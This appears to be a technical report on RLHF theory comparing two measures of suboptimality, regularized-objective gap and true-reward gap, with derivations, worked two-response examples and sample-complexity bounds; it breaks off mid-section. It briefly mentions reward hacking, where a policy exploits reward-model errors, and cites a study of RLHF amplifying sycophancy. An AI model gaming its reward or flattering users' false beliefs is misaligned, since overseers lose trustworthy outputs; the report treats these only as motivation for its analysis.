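# Two ways to measure suboptimality in KL-regularized RLHF: the regularized objective and the true reward

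## What are the two measures of suboptimality, and why are there two?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. Most versions also subtract a penalty from the score, equal to a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model being trained and the original. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls KL divergence the most popular regularizer in RLHF as of 2026.

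Theorists who study KL-regularized RLHF want to know how far the trained model falls short of the best one available, and how much preference data it takes to make that shortfall small. Some measure the shortfall in reward alone, while others measure it in reward minus the KL penalty. Both groups call the result "suboptimality" and often use the same symbol for it.

### Prompts, responses and preferences

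The usual mathematical setting is a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step. A prompt $x$ is drawn from a fixed distribution, and the language model produces a response $y$. Real models generate responses token by token, but Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that the whole response can be treated as one action, because each new state is just the text so far plus one token, with no outside randomness. The resulting set of actions is finite but enormous. A language model is a policy $\pi$, which assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

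Each response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes. What people supply is comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, connects the two:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Some allowance for noise is hard to avoid. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) picked the best of four texts themselves and agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

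Preference probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so comparison data cannot identify a constant added to every reward for a given prompt. That constant does not affect either measure of suboptimality, because each takes the difference between two policies on the same prompts and the constant cancels.

Theorists have to restrict the form of $r^*$ to prove anything about learning it. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume it is linear, $r_\theta(x,y) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features and $\theta$ is an unknown vector of weights. For a language model, the features are the pretrained network's outputs just before its last layer. Fixing the features simplifies the analysis, but developers of real reward models usually train them too. Other theorists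 allow much richer families of reward functions, but they commonly assume that the family contains the true reward, so the learned reward's errors would vanish with enough of the right data.

The estimated reward $\hat r$ is the maximum likelihood estimate, the reward function under which the observed choices were most probable. It maximizes the sum of $\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$ over the dataset, where $y^+$ is the response a person preferred and $y^-$ is the one they rejected. With linear rewards, this is ordinary logistic regression on differences of features.

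### The penalty and the policy that maximizes the penalized objective

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. The KL divergence of a policy from it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

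averaged over prompts. If the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. It is zero when the policies coincide, and infinite if the trained policy ever gives a response that the reference policy never would. The order of the arguments matters. This order, the "reverse" KL, averages over the trained policy's own responses and charges heavily for those that the reference policy would rarely give.

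Ziegler and colleagues, following earlier work on dialogue systems, added the penalty to their preference training of GPT-2 for three reasons. First, it keeps some randomness in the output. Second, it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. Third, it was part of the definition of their style tasks, since they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In the second role, the penalty is protection against a faulty reward model, while in the third it is something people want in its own right.

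There are now two objectives to write down. The expected true reward is $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r^*(x,y)]$. The regularized objective subtracts the penalty, weighted by the KL coefficient $\beta > 0$:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Unusually for an objective in reinforcement learning, $J_\beta$ has a maximizer that one can write down exactly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation, which takes a few lines. First pull out a factor of $-\beta$:

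$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r^*(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

The reward term equals $\log \exp(r^*/\beta)$, so it can move inside the logarithm, where the denominator becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r^*/\beta)$. That quantity is positive but does not sum to one over responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r^*(x,y)/\beta)$, turns it into a proper policy:

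$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r^*(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The division leaves behind a term in $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$ at all. The objective is therefore

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only between identical distributions. So $\pi^*_\beta$, the regularized optimum, is the unique maximizer. It is the reference policy reweighted: each response gains or loses probability according to the exponential of its reward. (Rafailov and colleagues went on to solve the formula for the reward, which let them fit a policy to comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. That method is DPO, direct preference optimization.)

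Suppose there is one prompt with two responses, whose rewards are 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each half the time. The regularized optimum $\pi^*_\beta$ gives the better response 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 52.5% at $\beta = 10$, and more than 99.99% at $\beta = 0.1$. In general, $\pi^*_\beta$ approaches the reference policy as $\beta \to \infty$. As $\beta \to 0$, it concentrates on the highest-reward response among those with nonzero probability under the reference policy. If several responses tie, it divides its probability among them in proportion to their reference probabilities.

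How fast the true reward of $\pi^*_\beta$ approaches the maximum depends on how rare the best response is under the reference policy. For multi-step problems with a uniform reference policy, *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) bounds the loss in true reward by $\beta H\log|\mathcal{A}|$, where $H$ is the effective number of steps and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. In the one-step setting with a non-uniform reference policy, the corresponding bound for a prompt is $\beta$ times the logarithm of one over the reference probability of its best response.

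### The two gaps

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that comes out of training. Its regularized gap is its shortfall on the regularized objective,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta),$$

where the equality is just the last line of the derivation above. Liu uses the same identity for problems with many steps, with the divergence taken between whole trajectories. So anyone who proves that the regularized gap is small has proved that $\hat\pi$ nearly reproduces one particular probability distribution, to an accuracy that depends on $\beta$.

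The reward gap is $J(\pi^c) - J(\hat\pi)$, the difference in true reward between a comparison policy $\pi^c$, called the comparator, and the learned policy $\hat\pi$, without the KL penalty. It means little unless the comparator is specified. In the two-response example with $\beta = 1$, suppose the learned policy gives the better response 90% of the time. Its regularized gap is about 0.09. Its reward gap is 0.10 if the comparator always gives the better response, but $-0.17$ if the comparator is the regularized optimum, which earns less true reward than the learned policy.

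Papers differ in which policy they use as the comparator. Zhu and colleagues use the policy that always picks the response with the highest true reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) allows any comparator, and its guarantee weakens as the comparator gets harder to learn about from the data.

Both gaps use the true reward $r^*$, so they differ from the numbers a developer sees during training. Training maximizes the estimated reward $\hat r$ minus the penalty, because $r^*$ is unavailable. The documentation of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, an open implementation of RLHF, lists the KL divergence from the reference policy and an "RLHF reward" among its logged metrics. The "RLHF reward" is the reward model's score minus the $\beta$-weighted penalty, which looks very much like $J_\beta$ with $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$. The substitution matters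 because a model's true quality can fall while its score under the reward model keeps rising, as Huang and colleagues describe. Lambert's lecture slides on the subject describe the usual pattern as improvement early in training followed by decline. The penalized score can also rise during such a decline if the estimated reward grows faster than the penalty.

Real people's true reward is unknown, so outside of theorems one can compute either gap only when the experimenter has defined the true reward. Ziegler and colleagues did this in one experiment. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews, treated its output as the true reward, and simulated a person who always chose the text with the higher reward. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated queries, their method raised this reward nearly as much as training on it directly did. Because they knew the reward, they could also estimate how much of it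 an optimal policy would earn at each KL divergence and compare their trained policies with that optimum.

Notation differs between papers. Rafailov, Song, Huang, Liu and their colleagues write $\beta$ for the weight on the penalty, as above. Many of the papers on sample complexity write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$, so a large $\eta$ means a weak penalty. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, use $\eta$ for the weight itself and $\beta$ for the strength of a correction for uncertainty. Huang and colleagues use $J$ for the true reward alone, while Xiong and colleagues and Song and colleagues use it for the penalized objective. This report states every result in terms of $\beta$, and $J$ without a subscript never includes the penalty.

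### Coverage, and where the data come from

How small either gap can be depends on whether the comparisons say anything about the responses that matter. If the policy that collected the data almost never gave a certain kind of response, the estimated reward for that kind is close to a guess. Coverage is the general name for how well the data-collecting policy samples the responses that another policy would give. In the simplest case the data come from the reference policy, and Huang and colleagues measure its coverage of a policy $\pi$ by the average ratio

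$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Smaller coefficients are better, and the minimum is 1. The 90/10 policy from the earlier example has a coefficient of 1.64. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 1% has a coefficient of 100.

The more important choice is which policies the data must cover. Single-policy coverage requires a small coefficient only for the comparator, while all-policy coverage requires one for every policy that training might produce. Song and colleagues define a strict version of all-policy coverage, called global coverage, which caps the ratio for every policy and every response. If the policies are unrestricted, a small cap is nearly impossible for text. Some policy always gives the response that the reference policy is least likely to give. With N possible responses,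 the reference policy gives that one with probability at most 1/N, so the cap must be at least N. Their weaker condition, local coverage, caps the ratio only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy.

One can also define coverage through rewards instead of probabilities. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) compare how much two candidate reward functions could disagree about a single response with how much they disagree on average over the data. With linear rewards, this coverage depends on whether the collected responses vary along every direction of the feature space. This is often a much weaker requirement than coverage based on probabilities, because the data can show how a response's features affect its reward even if that response never appeared in the data.

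In offline learning, the dataset is fixed before training starts, so training cannot improve poor coverage. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) studies this setting and uses the regularized gap as its measure. The learner receives $n$ logged responses with noisy reward ratings and must output a policy without collecting more data. In online learning, the learner collects new feedback on responses from its current policy, so the data can cover new responses as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues tried both approaches. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained with online data 71% of the time. For the simpler task of continuing a text with positive sentiment, the two approaches performed equally well. Song and colleagues use "online" in a narrower sense, for methods that sample from the current policy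 during training but gather no new human comparisons.

### How the penalized objective became a target

In early 2023 the natural measure was the reward gap. Zhu and colleagues fitted a reward to comparisons, took the policy that picks the top-scoring response for each prompt, and measured how much less true reward it earned than the best possible policy. This definition has no KL term. They saw regularization during policy training as one way to be cautious about responses that the data barely cover, but valued it only as a means of earning true reward.

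At the end of that year, Xiong and colleagues made the regularized objective $J_\beta$ the target. They measured the learned policy's shortfall on it and proved guarantees for offline, online and mixed data. They argued that a policy that only maximizes reward is typically deterministic, giving one response per prompt, and that nobody wants a generative model like that. Such a policy loses diversity and fidelity to the original model's broad competence. For example, a model can maximize a safety reward by declining to answer anything. They also illustrate the problem in two dimensions, where the original model is a cluster of Gaussian blobs and the reward is how far to the right a point lies. With a substantial penalty, the optimal policy is a version of the blobs shifted to the right. As the penalty shrinks, the policy moves further right and the original structure disappears.

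Xiong and colleagues also justify the KL penalty by citing reward hacking, where a policy exploits errors in the reward model. That is a good reason to train with a penalty, but a weaker reason to include one in the measure of suboptimality, because they define $J_\beta$ with the true reward, which has no errors to exploit. Their stronger argument for measuring suboptimality with $J_\beta$ is that staying close to the original model has some value even when the reward is exactly right. Ziegler and colleagues relied on that idea in 2019 for their style tasks.

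The regularized measure also turned out to allow better sample bounds. Zhao and colleagues criticize the earlier theory for still choosing the greedy policy, and the first papers on the regularized objective for analyzing it with the old techniques, which gave sample requirements growing as $1/\epsilon^2$ for a permitted gap of $\epsilon$. They showed that growth of $1/\epsilon$ is enough for the regularized gap when $\epsilon$ is small and coverage is good enough. Several papers with similarly fast rates followed.

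Huang and colleagues returned to the older measure, true reward, in a 2024 paper about overoptimization, which treated the KL penalty as a tool that may or may not work. In March 2026, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorted the literature by the objective each paper used to measure suboptimality. Papers that use the unregularized reward still get $1/\epsilon^2$ rates, even when the algorithms they study use a KL penalty, while the fast rates come from papers that use the penalized objective. Ji and colleagues' own results concern regret, the sum of the gaps over all rounds of online learning. They caution that when $\beta$ is large, the two objectives are far apart, and an algorithm with very low regret on the penalized objective may not achieve the best possible regret on reward.

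## Can the two measures rank the same policies differently?

The two measures can rank the same policies differently, even with one prompt and two responses. In the earlier example, the true rewards are 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each response half the time, and β = 1. The table compares a policy that always gives the better response with the regularized optimum and the reference policy.

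| Policy | Chance of the better response | True reward $J$ | KL from the reference | $J_\beta$ | Regularized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.313 |
| Regularized optimum | 73.1% | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0 |
| Reference | 50% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.120 |

The policy that is always right has the highest true reward and the reference has the lowest, but the regularized measure ranks the reference above the policy that is always right. Moving from the reference to that policy raises the true reward by 0.5 but adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ to the KL divergence, so at β = 1 the penalty exceeds the gain.

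Two policies can also tie on one measure but differ widely on the other. A policy that gives the better response about 92% of the time has the same regularized gap as the reference, 0.120, but its true reward is 0.92 and the reference's is 0.50. They tie because the policy that maximizes the regularized objective lies between them.

### The regularized gap as a divergence from one policy

Recall that the regularized gap is β times the learned policy's KL divergence from the regularized optimum:

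$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta).$$

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang et al., 2026) shows that the identity holds for any policy with a finite divergence from the reference, including policies that maximizing a penalized reward would not produce.

In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use the identity to evaluate trained policies. They trained policies on responses sampled from the reference policy, in a problem small enough to compute the optimum, and plotted each policy's divergence from $\pi^*_\beta$. They note that this divergence falls exactly when the regularized objective rises. Their own method converged to the optimum on this data, but the usual policy-gradient method with a KL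 penalty did not.

The regularized gap is a divergence, so it depends on every probability in the distribution. Suppose both responses in the example had a reward of 1. Every policy would then earn the same true reward. The regularized optimum would be the 50/50 reference, and a policy that always gave the first response would have a regularized gap of 0.693. That policy's lack of variety is a fault only if someone wants varied responses.

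In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) draws a similar contrast between two uses of one fitted reward. When the fitted reward is used to build the randomized policy, Kang measures the regularized gap, which is zero only if the whole distribution is right. When it is used to pick the top-scoring response, Kang measures the true reward lost compared with the best response. This loss is zero whenever the fitted reward ranks the best response first. In the example, estimated reward differences of 0.01 and 100 both select the better response, so no true reward is lost in either case, but the regularized gaps of the corresponding randomized policies are about 0.118 and 0.313.

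### Converting one gap into the other

The relation between the two measures is exact. Let $\pi^\circ$ be any comparator with a finite divergence from the reference. By definition, $J(\pi) = J_\beta(\pi) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for every policy. Write this for $\pi^\circ$ and for $\hat\pi$, subtract, and use the identity above to replace each $J_\beta$ by $J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)$ minus that policy's regularized gap. The common term cancels, leaving

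$$\underbrace{J(\pi^\circ) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{reward gap}} = \underbrace{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)}_{\text{regularized gap}} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta) + \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

The first term on the right is the learned policy's shortfall on the regularized objective. The second subtracts the comparator's shortfall on that objective, since the comparator is usually not the regularized optimum either. The bracket removes the penalties for each policy's distance from the reference, which are part of the regularized objective but not of the true reward. With the reference as the learned policy and the always-right policy as the comparator, the three terms are 0.120, −0.313 and 0.693, which add up to 0.500, the difference in the table's reward column.

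The conversion also gives the exact condition for a disagreement. Policy $a$ earns more true reward than policy $b$ but scores lower on the regularized objective when

$$0 < J(a) - J(b) < \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

Both measures rank two policies in the same order when the policies have the same divergence from the reference. They disagree only when the policy with the higher reward also has the higher divergence, and its extra reward per unit of extra divergence is less than β. The always-right policy gains 0.5 in reward over the reference at a divergence of 0.693, or about 0.72 per unit. On the regularized objective, it therefore scores below the reference at β = 1 and would score above it at any β below 0.72.

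Lowering β can move a ranking toward the order of true reward, but never away from it. One can read this off the condition, and it also follows from a more general result by Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. For a fixed prompt, policy $q$ and two coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, that result becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*_{\beta_2}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*_{\beta_1}) = \log\frac{Z_{\beta_2}}{Z_{\beta_1}} + J(q)\left(\frac{1}{\beta_1} - \frac{1}{\beta_2}\right).$$

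The right-hand side depends on the policy only through its true reward. When $\beta_2 < \beta_1$, the last bracket is negative, so policies with more true reward gain more from the change. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recovers the formula for $J_\beta$ in its appendix by letting $\beta_1$ go to infinity, which makes the first optimum the reference policy.

Which terms of the conversion matter depends on the comparator. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), a study of methods that draw several responses and choose among them by estimated reward, measures true reward against the reward-maximizing policy and says its results extend to the regularized optimum as the comparator. In the example, the true rewards of these two comparators differ by 0.269, so switching between them changes a learned policy's reward gap by that amount. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs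 from User-Edits* (2026) uses the regularized optimum and calls the resulting reward gap "unregularized sub-optimality", on the grounds that developers often want to compete with the regularized policy but care only about the unregularized cost. With this comparator the middle term is zero, but the bracket remains and can make the reward gap negative. For the always-right policy, the gap is 0.313 + 0.111 − 0.693 = −0.269.

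For an arbitrary comparator $\pi^\circ$, dropping the two terms that can only reduce the reward gap shows that this gap is at most the regularized gap plus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) has a term of this kind in its guarantee, and its proof also drops a KL divergence because it cannot be negative. The proof sets $\beta$ to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons, so the term shrinks as the data grow, whereas with a fixed $\beta$ it would stay the same size.

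### What a small error in the reward does to each measure

So far the policies were arbitrary. A policy trained on an estimated reward deviates from the regularized optimum in a particular way. Write $\hat r = r^* + \delta$, where δ is the error, and suppose training finds the exact maximizer of the estimated reward minus the penalty. Then

$$\hat\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r^*+\delta)/\beta} \propto \pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)\,e^{\delta(x,y)/\beta}.$$

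The learned policy is the regularized optimum reweighted by the exponential of the error. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives an exact formula for the regularized gap in this case. For one prompt it is

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\delta] + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[e^{-\delta/\beta}\big].$$

When δ is small compared with β, the second term is approximately $-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\delta] + \mathrm{Var}_{\hat\pi}(\delta)/(2\beta)$. The averages cancel and only the variance remains. To this order it makes no difference whether one takes the variance under the learned policy or under the regularized optimum, so

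$$\text{regularized gap} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*_\beta}(\delta)}{2\beta}.$$

Halving the error cuts the gap to a quarter, and the sign of the error does not matter. An error that is the same for every response has no variance, so it does not add to the gap. Such a constant cannot be identified from comparisons, but for this reason it does not need to be.

True reward behaves differently. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) ask how preference training changes the average of any quantity measured on responses, such as how often a model agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that the change equals a covariance between that quantity and the exponential weight, divided by the average weight. They start from the reference policy and reweight it by the learned reward. The same algebra works if one starts from $\pi^*_\beta$, reweights it by the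 error, and measures true reward:

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*_\beta) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*_\beta}\big(r^*, e^{\delta/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big]} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*_\beta}(r^*,\delta)}{\beta}.$$

This is linear in the error and can have either sign. If the estimate tends to be too high on good responses and too low on bad ones, the learned policy earns more true reward than the regularized optimum. If it errs the other way, the policy earns less. (With many prompts, one computes the variance and the covariance within each prompt and then averages.)

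The two measures differ in order because the regularized optimum maximizes $J_\beta$ but not $J$. A small step away from it in any direction changes $J_\beta$ only at second order, while some steps increase $J$ at first order. In $J_\beta$, an equal first-order increase in the penalty cancels any first-order gain in true reward.

In the example, suppose the fitted reward puts the difference between the two responses at 1.1 instead of its true value of 1. The learned policy then gives the better response 75.0% of the time, and true reward rises by 0.019. If the fitted difference is 0.9, the policy gives the better response 71.1% of the time, and true reward falls by 0.020. The regularized gap is about 0.001 in both cases because it depends on the size of the error and hardly at all on its direction.

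Exaggerating the reward is equivalent to lowering β, since an estimate of $(1+c)\,r^*$ used with coefficient β produces exactly the regularized optimum for coefficient $\beta/(1+c)$. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) shows that the first and second derivatives of $\log Z$ with respect to $1/\beta$ are the mean and variance of the reward. Because variance is never negative, scaling up the reward by any amount can only raise its expected value. The derivative of the divergence from the reference is that variance times $1/\beta$, so the divergence grows too. A fitted difference of 2 gives a true reward of 0.881 and a regularized gap of 0.067, and as the exaggeration grows without limit, the policy approaches the top row of the table. True reward and the regularized gap both rise throughout, so the policy gets steadily worse under the regularized objective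 even as its true reward improves.

A worse reward model can produce a policy with higher true reward because the policy has in effect been trained with a weaker KL penalty, which the developer could have chosen directly. The worse model adds no new information about which response is better. The result is an improvement if the penalty is only a means to higher reward, but if the penalty is part of the goal, the policy has moved too far from the reference policy.

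The quadratic rule requires errors that are small compared with β. Liu shows that if the largest and smallest errors on a prompt differ by at most β, the regularized gap is less than 3/(4β) times the error's variance under the learned policy. Hong and colleagues need no limit on the size of the errors when the estimated reward is never below the true reward, as with learners that add a bonus for uncertainty. They prove that the gap is then at most 1/(2β) times the average squared error under the learned policy.

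A large β makes the rule accurate over a wider range. For that regime, Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derives an expansion for problems with many steps. In the one-step case it reads

$$J_\beta(\hat\pi) \approx J_\beta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(r^*) - \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\delta)}{2\beta}.$$

When the KL penalty is strong, training raises the regularized objective above the reference policy's only if the reward model's errors vary less than the true reward does.

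The same expansion gives the regularized gap of leaving the reference policy unchanged. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the policy that supplied the samples with the optimum regularized toward it, and finds a gap of approximately the variance of the sampling policy's reward divided by 2β. In the example this is 0.25/2 = 0.125, close to the exact 0.120 in the table. When rewards lie in a range of width $R$, the reference policy's gap is at most $R^2/(8\beta)$. Liu proves a bound of this type for many steps and remarks that no data is needed when regularization is very strong. At β = 10, the reference policy in the example is within 0.0125 of the best possible regularized value, but it still gives the worse response half the time.

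### Bounding true reward by the regularized gap

A small regularized gap does limit how far true reward can be from that of the regularized optimum. The argument takes two steps. Define the total variation distance between two policies as the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of responses. If rewards lie in a range of width $R$, two policies at total variation distance $t$ differ in expected reward by at most $Rt$. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* proves a version of this with an extra factor of two, which goes away if one measures rewards from the middle of their range. The second step is Pinsker's inequality, which says that total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Since the KL divergence from $\pi^*_\beta$ is the regularized gap divided by β,

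$$\big|J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*_\beta)\big| \le R\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{regularized gap}}{2\beta}}.$$

For the reference policy in the example, the bound is 0.245 and the actual difference is 0.231. For the policy that is always right, the bound is 0.396 and the actual difference is 0.269. The absolute value is needed because the difference can be positive or negative, depending on the learned policy.

The true reward can change by nearly as much as the square-root bound allows. A covariance is at most the product of two standard deviations, so the linear change in true reward is at most the standard deviation of $r^*$ times that of δ, divided by β. By the quadratic rule, the standard deviation of δ is about $\sqrt{2\beta \times \text{gap}}$, and the standard deviation of $r^*$ is at most $R/2$. Substituting both gives the Pinsker bound again. The bound is nearly attained when the errors are strongly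 correlated with the true reward and the rewards cluster at the two ends of their range, and it is loose when the errors are nearly uncorrelated with the true reward.

A small difference in true reward does not guarantee a small regularized gap. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* points out that a policy within a tiny total variation distance ε of the regularized optimum can have infinite KL divergence from the reference, because it only has to give probability ε to a response that the reference never gives. Its true reward then differs from the optimum's by at most $R\varepsilon$, but its regularized gap is infinite. Theorists usually exclude such cases by assuming a limit on the ratio between the policies' probabilities.

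The bound changes how fast a guarantee improves with data. Suppose a theorem says that after $n$ samples the regularized gap is at most $C/n$. The corresponding statement about true reward is

$$\big|J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*_\beta)\big| \le R\,\sqrt{\frac{C}{2\beta n}},$$

which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A hundred times more data cuts the first bound by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. In terms of sample needs, a fast rate of $1/\epsilon$ for the regularized gap becomes a slow rate of $1/\epsilon^2$ for true reward. The dependence on β gets worse as well. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) need a number of samples that grows as $1/(\beta\epsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors, for a regularized gap of ε. To use that result for a difference of ε in true reward, one must ask for a regularized gap of $2\beta\epsilon^2/R^2$,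 and the requirement becomes $1/(\beta^2\epsilon^2)$.

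## How much does a guarantee on the regularized objective say about true reward?

The sharpest sample bounds in this literature concern the regularized gap. The best of them bring it below ε with about $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ samples. To turn such a bound into a statement about true reward, one has to choose β small enough that the penalty itself costs little reward, and at a β that small the fast rate is gone. (Most of the results assume rewards between 0 and 1, and the sample counts here leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

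### The first bounds

Xiong and colleagues proved the first guarantees for this gap under preference feedback. They assume linear rewards, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and a weight vector of length at most $B$. Their bounds all contain the number

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{B}+e^{-B}},$$

which is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve $\sigma$ at a reward difference of $B$. When $B$ is large, the curve is nearly flat there. People pick the better response almost every time, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is. The number of comparisons grows as $1/\gamma^2$, which is about 26 for $B=1$ and about 22,600 for $B=5$.

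The offline method is pessimistic. It marks down the estimated value of each policy according to how little the data reveal about that policy, then maximizes the result minus the KL penalty. With high probability, the learned policy satisfies

$$J_\beta(\pi^\circ) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2w\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^\circ)] - \nu\,\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}, \qquad w \approx \sqrt{d}/\gamma,$$

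for every comparator $\pi^\circ$ that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of a linear reward. Here $\phi(x,\pi^\circ)$ is the average feature vector of the comparator's responses, and $\nu$ is a baseline vector that the developer picks in advance. The matrix $\Sigma$ records the comparisons: each one adds the outer product of the feature difference between its two responses. The norm is small if the dataset has many comparisons along the direction from $\nu$ to the comparator's features. With $n$ comparisons spread evenly over all $d$ directions, it shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$, and a gap of ε takes about $d^2/(\gamma^2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons.

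The online method needs a number of comparisons of the same order, but makes no assumption about coverage. In each round, a "main agent" maximizes the fitted reward minus the penalty. A second policy, the "enhancer", is chosen to give responses whose features differ from the main agent's in the directions with the least data, subject to a limit on how far the two policies can differ. People then compare the responses of the two. About $d\log d$ rounds of $d/(\gamma^2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons each are enough. The guarantee covers only one of the main agent's successive policies, which has to be identified using a validation set.

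Neither count contains β, so the bounds give the same number of comparisons for a strong penalty as for a negligible one. The $1/\epsilon^2$ scaling is the same as for maximizing reward with no penalty.

### Why the penalized objective is easier to learn

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues traced the slow rate to the way such proofs handle the penalty. Write $\hat r = r^* + \delta$ for the estimated reward, and let $\hat\pi$ maximize the estimated reward minus the penalty. The proofs start from an exact formula:

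$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\delta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[\delta] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

They drop the last term, since it can only reduce the gap, and bound the two averages separately by the typical size of the error. After $n$ samples that size is about $1/\sqrt n$, so the bound is also about $1/\sqrt n$.

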